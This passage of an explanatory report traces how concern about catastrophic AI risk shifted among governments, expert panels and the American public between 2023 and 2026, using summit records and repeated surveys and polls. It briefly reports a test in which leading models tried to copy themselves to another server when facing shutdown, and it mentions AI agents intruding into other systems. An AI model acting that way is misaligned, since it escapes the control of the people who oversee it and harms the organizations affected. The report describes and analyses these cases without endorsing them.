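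Companies had promised in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks, and many did so. None presented its plan on the summit's main stage, where they promoted new products instead, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes sessions on the plans and on security threats that participants hastily arranged in hotels around the city. So people who had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were still doing so in Paris, but mostly to one another. (Mistral, France's leading AI company, had also promised a plan in Seoul, and Wildeford could find no trace of it.)

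JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He was there to talk about "AI opportunity". The Washington Times (2025) reported his most quoted line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and his next sentence, that "it will be won by building". His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's best, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs.

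None of Vance's four points was about how likely a catastrophe is. He did forecast that AI "will never replace human beings", but he was talking about work. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent, as the median AI researcher did, could have made all four points if they cared more about American leadership or thought that regulation would not help.

The United States and Britain then refused to sign the joint statement, for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. Britain complained that it was too vague about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". A government spokesperson quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* added that Britain agreed with much of the text. Britain at least objected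 that the statement gave too little weight to danger, although national security is a broader subject than human extinction.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change" (UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented this focus as the institute's priority all along, but in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation too (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

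Kyle continued to raise the more speculative danger. In a statement to Parliament ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he cited Bengio's report in saying that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore these risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh also quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

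The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also defend American companies against unnecessary foreign regulation. The statement does not mention the possibility of people losing control of AI. But the government kept part of the old concern, since an engineered pandemic is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

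According to Kraus, some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy because people also used the term for work on misinformation, race and gender. A politician could therefore avoid the word without having any opinion about extinction. This makes word counts hard to interpret, including Kraus's finding that "safety" appears zero times in the AI statement that the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued in June 2025. His stronger evidence is that the statement also leaves out particular dangers, such as AI-assisted biological threats, even though the G7 leaders had endorsed a code of conduct in 2023 that dealt with them.

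### Good riddance, winter or swing?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted by the change and saw an opportunity to "once and for all marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI" (MacCarthy (2025), *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*). He thinks policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the elastic term "AI safety" to placate the people who were worried.

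This is close to what Kuran calls preference falsification. If MacCarthy is right, most governments had never believed in the danger, and in Paris they could stop pretending. This is plausible for some of the 22 countries that signed both texts. But he names no politician who felt this way, and Kyle is a poor fit, since he kept warning about loss of control when he could easily have stopped. MacCarthy also disagrees with the worried side less than his title suggests, since he wants governments to keep testing whether models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

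Campos and Touzet feared an "AI safety winter", like the earlier "AI winters" when funding for AI research and interest in it fell. They still saw some promising signs, including the draft European rules for general-purpose models and Britain's refusal to sign the summit statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the organizers had "excised" discussion of risk from the summit. He advised against trying to return the next summit, in India, to a focus on safety. He preferred a separate process focused narrowly on security, which he thought the Trump administration might find less threatening. He also thought a major security incident could make governments pay attention again.

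Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, thought people were overreacting to the latest news. The consensus about AI had been different in each year from 2022 to 2025, so he expected it to be "quite different" again in 2026. He was right, although the New Delhi summit in February 2026 still followed the Paris agenda and governments did not refocus on catastrophic risk until the autumn.

### Why the language changed

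France's industrial aims came first. In late 2023, around the time it signed the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Eighteen months earlier, France itself had proposed extending the act to such models. Kraus links the reversal to the rise of Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and early member of Macron's party, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". By July 2024, France had "deprioritized" the Bletchley risks for its own summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

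At that point Donald Trump had not won the election, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not release its R1 model until January 2025, so neither event can have caused the original French change of agenda. The summit also served France's aims well, since Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

American pressure might still have shaped the final wording. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the *Times* of London reported during the summit that the United States had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. But the published statement mentions both the United Nations and the environment. If the report is correct, France accepted only the demand that suited its own agenda, which was to leave out existential risk. Transformer had leaked a draft the week before and found the final text identical to it.

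The new administration explains much more of what happened after Paris, both in Washington and elsewhere. Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and his government objected to European rules for American technology companies. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with him over trade or defence became reluctant to raise AI safety. If so, they were withholding their opinions because they feared another government's reaction. Britain's choice of the word "security" fits this explanation, because it let the institute carry on under a name that was easier to defend in Washington.

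DeepSeek made competition with China feel more urgent and gave governments a reason to hurry. Its R1 model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Rob Reich, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), compares its effect to a flash flood. But R1 offered little reassurance about catastrophe, because a cheap, capable model that anyone can download is harder to keep away from terrorists than one that a few American companies control.

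The effect of lobbying is difficult to separate from the other causes. O represented Mistral, but he argued for something the French government wanted anyway. Much larger companies also lobbied, and their growing revenues made the benefits of AI easier to believe in. A government that expects larger benefits may sensibly become more willing to accept a risk without changing its view of the risk itself.

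Governments were also copying one another. Macron said in Paris that Europe would simplify its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world" (DFRLab, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025). He was responding to other countries' choices, not inferring from them that AI was safe. Strict rules put a country at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have lax ones, so each government that relaxes its rules gives the next a reason to follow. This copying can spread to every government without ministers changing their opinions of the danger.

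That leaves the possibility that governments had learned something reassuring. Bouverot came closest to claiming this when she said before the summit that there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control, and described the time of the Bletchley summit as a bit of a science fiction moment. No system had escaped, but none had in 2023 either, when France signed a declaration about issues of control, and the more recent evidence gave slightly more reason for concern. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that several leading models had tried to copy themselves to another server in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. The attempts failed, and an artificial test shows only what a model might do. Still, it is hard to find a discovery from these months that should have reassured a well-informed minister.

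French ambition therefore best explains the Paris agenda, and the change of government in Washington best explains how widely the new language spread during 2025. DeepSeek strengthened both influences. News about the risk itself explains almost none of the change in official language.

### A concern that few governments held

Britain had put catastrophic risk at the top of the diplomatic agenda, with what the Carnegie Endowment calls strong American support. Fifteen months after Bletchley, with France as host and a different president in the United States, the subject disappeared from the joint text. The Bletchley signatories had no treaty to leave and no law to repeal, so they could drop the subject with almost no difficulty.

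Concern among governments was as fragile as cascade theory would predict, although it was broken by a change of summit host and an election rather than by the contrary evidence the theory describes. Attention that depends on so few people can also return quickly, as it did in autumn 2026. In the meantime, the work that continued was mostly work that had staff and a budget. The British institute kept testing models, several national institutes worked together on tests, and Bengio's panel had its report to produce.

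Much the same is true of the period from the SB 1047 veto to the G7 statement. Newsom said he shared the fear of a catastrophe when he vetoed the bill, and Kyle repeated the warning when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Others, including Vance and Lutnick, may never have thought the danger was serious, in which case the election replaced worried officials with unworried ones without anyone having to change their mind. A fall in policy salience is evidence that belief fell only if risk estimates fell too. Governments do not publish their ministers' estimates, but researchers and forecasters kept giving theirs throughout these months.

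## Expert views from 2024 to mid-2026

Catastrophic risk became a lower priority for most governments between the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the New Delhi summit in February 2026. No survey from the period shows a matching decline in experts' concern that politicians might have been following. But most of the surveys used different questions and different respondents, so even a fairly large change could have gone undetected.

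### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Every month for three years, members receive new questions and reply with forecasts and written reasons. The answers to many of the questions will eventually be known, which will show who forecasts well. The Institute also surveys 1,400 members of the public.

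Experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. But the professions hardly differ as groups. Only 7.8 percent of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Economists as a group are no more sceptical about AI's progress than people in the industry. So much disagreement within every profession is hard to explain if experts mostly copy their colleagues.

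In April and May 2026, nine months after the panel's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked members how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to compare the importance of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members assign a probability to each level, which gives an expected level for each person. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The expected level stayed within one point for 74 percent of them, rose by more than a point for 15 percent and fell by more than a point for 11 percent.

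That makes about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. The averages are more informative. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament hardly brought the two groups closer on extinction, so nine months of news about AI apparently had more effect, at least on this easier question.

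The scale measures how much experts expect AI to matter, not whether they expect it to do harm. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill most people could both choose level 9 or 10. In the same survey, 57.5 percent of the experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The rise is therefore no evidence of growing concern. It does rule out one reason why concern might have fallen, which is that experts had decided AI would be less important than they had thought.

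### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, did ask about danger. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of that size in two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

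| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever become large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

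Even the 10 percent figure is below the 12 percent the median AI expert gave for a catastrophe of this size in the 2022 tournament. But many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while LEAP recruited prominent people from several professions, so the difference does not show that anyone became less worried.

The gap between the two rows matters more for whether concern could reverse. Suppose a researcher gives exactly these answers for 2100 and thinks that progress will be either slow or rapid. If she puts the probability of rapid progress at p, her overall estimate of a catastrophe, in percent, is

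2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p

At p = 0.2 her estimate is 3.6 percent. If impressive new models persuade her to raise p to 0.6, her estimate nearly doubles to 6.8 percent, even though she thinks each future is as dangerous as before and has not asked anyone else's opinion. If a thousand researchers reasoned like her, their estimates would all rise at once, and to outsiders they would seem to be following one another. A couple of years of disappointing progress could lower their estimates just as quickly. Her estimate has to stay between 2 and 10 percent unless she changes her mind about how dangerous each future is.

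Asking both questions again would help to distinguish this kind of movement from imitation. If news about AI's progress is the cause, p should change while the answers in the table stay roughly the same. If people are copying their colleagues' overall level of alarm, the answers in the table should change too. The test is imperfect because people can also copy each other's views about how fast AI will improve.

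LEAP does not provide a usable figure for p. Early reports said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out that members had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the previous five years. A member who expects slow progress but thinks most of the others will call it rapid should give a high number. The Institute corrected its wording but defended the question because it could eventually check the answers. The question is awkward for studying herding because answering it well requires each expert to guess what the others will say.

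Evidence about the speed of AI progress can arrive suddenly. In the April and May survey, members forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

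The median expert on the panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

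### Asking the same people about catastrophe twice

LEAP's members have answered the question about AI's importance twice but the question about catastrophe only once. The Institute plans to repeat many of its questions, so it may eventually have data on whether members' views about catastrophe have changed. Other researchers have asked the same people about catastrophe more than once, but only over short periods. The 2022 tournament lasted four months. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the spring 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, which lasted eight weeks. Nobody seems to have asked a group of experts for their estimates around the time of the 2023 statements and then asked the same group again in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether individual experts changed their views over the years when official language changed.

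A Delphi study comes close to the right method. The same experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind they knew about, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

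On average, they gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, if governments and companies took no further precautions. The figure was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent. The estimate for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, also fell, from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

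These numbers are far higher than LEAP's 0.08 or 1 percent by 2030, mainly because the definitions differ. The Delphi experts counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050 and, if it happened, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts were still more worried, since they gave a higher figure for a single risk under a stricter rule about deaths, but the two panels are much closer than a comparison of 21.5 percent with 1 percent suggests.

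The remaining difference probably comes from who took part. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and asked each about the dangers they work on. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and could revise their own, so the final figures are less independent than 214 separate opinions would be. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree with eminent colleagues, but people can still move towards the middle of the group's answers. The main results give the panel's final answers rather than how far each person moved, and three rounds over three months cover too short a period to show a trend since 2023.

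People who work full time on existential risk gave much higher estimates. Before an invitation-only summit in February 2026, 59 leading members of that field answered a survey and let the organizers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not specify AI as the cause, although most of them clearly had it in mind. The organizers had selected people who already thought the danger was serious, and one critic complained that many had also read essays by prominent members of the same circle before answering. The survey therefore does not show what AI experts in general believe.

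It is slightly more useful as a sign of whether the most worried people had become less worried after the Paris summit. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between 20 and 25 percent. Three years later, a similar community gave about the same answer, although most of the people were different and the question was broader.

However, their priorities may have been shifting. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger that AI itself takes over, almost entirely because of those who expected advanced AI later. A single probability of "extinction or disempowerment" would not show a group's concern moving from one danger to another if the concern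 stayed equally strong.

### Do worried researchers know the arguments?

Researchers who worry about catastrophe without knowing the arguments for doing so are presumably relying on other people's judgement, which would make them followers in a cascade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence about how common they are. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may well have meant both, since a real danger can still be exaggerated.

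Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the technical name for Hinton's argument that AI systems will seek control as a means to other goals. Another 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard it mentioned. At least 40 percent of the sample therefore thought researchers should be concerned but had at most heard mention of the term for one of the main reasons for concern.

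But they are not all followers. About half of the respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea without the jargon. Fear of AI-designed viruses doesn't depend on that idea.

Field was more interested in the sceptics, and suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, because respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. But the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The sample also included a handful of safety researchers who knew the terms and were very worried, and they could have produced much of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are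 already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages. Three warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. None of the passages clearly changed anyone's views, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, if sceptics merely lacked an introduction to the arguments, reading a few pages by Stuart Russell should have had some visible effect on their views.

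### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The best evidence that few AI researchers are seriously concerned about extinction comes from a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). In June and July 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey asked respondents to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Far more named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or job losses (7.1 percent). Hype about AI was also a more common answer than existential risk. On a separate question, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

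Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group, 4.0 percent, mentioned keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the two groups together make up at most 7.4 percent of respondents. Adding everyone who mentioned superintelligent AI, human disempowerment or unspecified fears about safety would bring the total to at most 12 percent.

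This finding is compatible with the profession's median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, partly because the two questions measure different things. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and who is certain that it is already spreading misinformation, may well name misinformation as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median estimate would be 5 percent and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

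That explanation isn't quite enough. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If the London respondents had the same views, and every mention of extinction, control or alignment came from the most worried 38 percent, four in five of that group would still have named something else as their main worry. People who really believe there is a one in ten chance of human extinction but worry more about fake videos must think extinction is very far off, feel they can do nothing about it, or not take their own estimate very seriously.

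The last of these probably plays a part. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. One face certainly has a star on it and three others might. Someone asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up can reasonably answer one in six, but four in six is also reasonable if the question is whether a star *could* come up. Some researchers who say 5 percent for extinction may be giving the second kind of answer.

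The surveys also sampled different groups. The London team wrote to people who had published any kind of AI paper, including scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields, while AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading venues. Response rates were low, at about 8 and 15 percent, so either survey could have missed a large part of the profession.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as prophets. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This criticism has merit, but their own question records only a person's first worry. Their conclusion that researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology is also hard to reconcile with their finding that about half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is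 inevitable, while only a quarter disagreed. Their survey did not define the term, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind, but few people would use it for ordinary software.

Together, the two surveys suggest that most AI researchers accept that a catastrophe is possible, but that it is the foremost concern for only somewhere between one in thirty and one in eight. Campaigners may not realize this. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most worried about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts of the risk to be higher than they were.

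The London result also limits how much imitation there can have been. If concern had spread through the profession by imitation in spring 2023, many researchers should still have had extinction on their minds a year later. Either it never reached most of them or it had already faded, and there is no way to tell which because nobody asked the same open question in 2022. In both cases, the typical researcher's concern in 2024 was already too low to fall much. The public warnings, however, depended on a fairly small number of people. If they had stopped, few of their colleagues would have felt strongly enough to take over.

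### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tests the expectation that people who have thought little about a subject are the easiest to persuade. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

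Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if nobody interferes with AI companies, rose by 6 points to 57 percent. That multiplies the odds by about 1.3, well below the doubling from one private impression in the worked example of a cascade. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Estimates tended to rise more among people who knew less, but two people are too few to show that the event reassured experts.

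The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after barely an hour. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves, and they collected the second set of answers in a room where Soares had just finished speaking. They had no comparison group and did not report asking anyone again weeks later. An equally persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers as far the other way. In the 2023 debate, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the question and hardly changed their mind. Opinions about AI catastrophe therefore seem easy to change in people new to the idea but very hard to change in people who have studied it, whichever side they are on.

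### What the signatories of 2023 say now

Few if any prominent signatories of the 2023 appeals appear to have publicly withdrawn their warning. Bruce Schneier came closest when he disavowed the word "extinction" in 2023, but he was correcting a misreading, not changing his mind.

Yoshua Bengio's outlook has changed more. In October 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that even a 1 percent chance of extinction was unacceptable and that major risks could appear within five to ten years. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin", Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest*. His optimism came from his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that has no goals of its own and can help keep other systems safe. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he argued that AI companies could prevent deception and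 loss of control with a single change to how they build their models. He also feared that their present methods were failing.

Bengio's optimism therefore depends on companies adopting the idea. It would lower his estimate of the danger more for a world that follows his advice than for the present course. He became optimistic much as he had become alarmed in 2023, by working on the technical problem himself. Other researchers can examine the method and decide whether they agree. His optimism would start a cascade in reverse only if they relaxed because he had, without examining the method.

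The lack of public withdrawals is weak evidence that the other signatories are as worried as they were. Someone whose fears have faded has little reason to announce it and may find it embarrassing, so a decline in concern can stay hidden too. Hundreds of the signatories' names are public, and a researcher could write to them and ask whether they would sign again. The replies could not be compared with earlier probability estimates, because the appeals never asked for any.

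## Public opinion from 2023 to autumn 2026

Since spring 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked the American public a few questions in the same words, though nobody has done this with the signatories of 2023. These repeated questions are the best guide to whether public worry rose or fell. One-off polls are far more common and often have more dramatic numbers, but they have no earlier figures for comparison.

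### The same questions, year after year

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter made the news, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, the total was 43 percent. MarketingProfs, using YouGov's data, reports that it was down to 36 percent around the start of December 2024, two months after the veto of SB 1047. It then rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025) and was 45 percent in March 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

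Worry about extinction therefore dipped, but the dip may have been unrelated to the veto, because it could have happened at any time in the year before December 2024. The Paris summit took place between the 36 percent and 37 percent readings, so it made no visible difference. The public then became more worried during the spring of 2025, as governments were dropping the subject from their statements, so Americans were not copying the official language.

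The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so a difference between two of them means little unless it exceeds about 5 points. The rise from 36 to 45 percent is well above that. The earlier fall is less certain because the 2023 figures come from short daily polls, while in 2026 YouGov asked the question near the end of a long questionnaire, after questions about deepfakes, jobs and weapons. More people were unsure in 2026, 18 percent against 13 percent in April 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, about 54 percent were concerned both times.

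Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has a longer series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| Repeated question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
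| Effects of AI on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | – | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Pew's measure of concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly moved since. But Pew asked the question in August 2024 and not again until June 2025, so it would have missed a dip that began and ended over the winter. The question also covers every kind of worry about AI, most of which have nothing to do with extinction.

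Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Although the 2023 and 2026 totals were similar, the share among adults under 30 rose from 30 to 47 percent over those three years, so older adults must have become somewhat less negative.

These series offer little evidence that public concern grew as more eminent people gave warnings. Hinton's departure from Google, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit all came between YouGov's first two readings, and concern about extinction was slightly lower in the second. Any effect had worn off by November. Britain may have been different. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) recorded a sudden 10-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The public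 also became more aware of ChatGPT and similar programs that year, so the rise could be a response to them or to the warnings.

YouGov polls people who sign up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) excludes such opt-in polls from its comparison because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3 percent agreed. The true level of concern may therefore differ from YouGov's 45 percent, but, as with the AI Impacts surveys, a constant bias would not create a dip and a recovery.

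### Single polls and their wording

In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central (2025) summarized the result as most Americans thinking that AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". If more than half thought the destruction of humanity likely, at least one respondent in ten must have thought both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still help someone start a war. But many of these respondents were probably agreeing with each statement because it sounded plausible by itself.

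The polls of September 2026 followed several intrusions by AI agents into other organizations' systems and calls from industry leaders to slow down. Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The gap between this 73 percent and YouGov's 45 percent is not evidence that worry had risen sharply since the spring. People can much more easily be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race. Quinnipiac also telephones randomly generated numbers, whereas YouGov surveys people online.

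The polling company Public First asked 2,064 adults for *Politico* how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, a suspicion that critics voiced about Sam Altman in 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

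Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask about the speed of development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five polls from 2026:

| Poll | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving "too quickly" | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | AI companies should stop or slow research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
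| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | AI companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is "developing too fast" | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is "advancing too quickly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart, so opinion can hardly have changed that much between them. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary. Thirty percent chose to stop development, compared with 12 percent in the CBS poll, where stopping had no end date. In January, well before the summer's incidents, a majority of voters in the Fox poll already thought AI was moving too quickly.

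### Agreement that costs nothing

People who tell a pollster that they worry about extinction may have hardly thought about it before being asked. When researchers asked British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list, about 9 percent mentioned AI. Climate change appeared in 58 percent of the answers and nuclear weapons in 42 percent.

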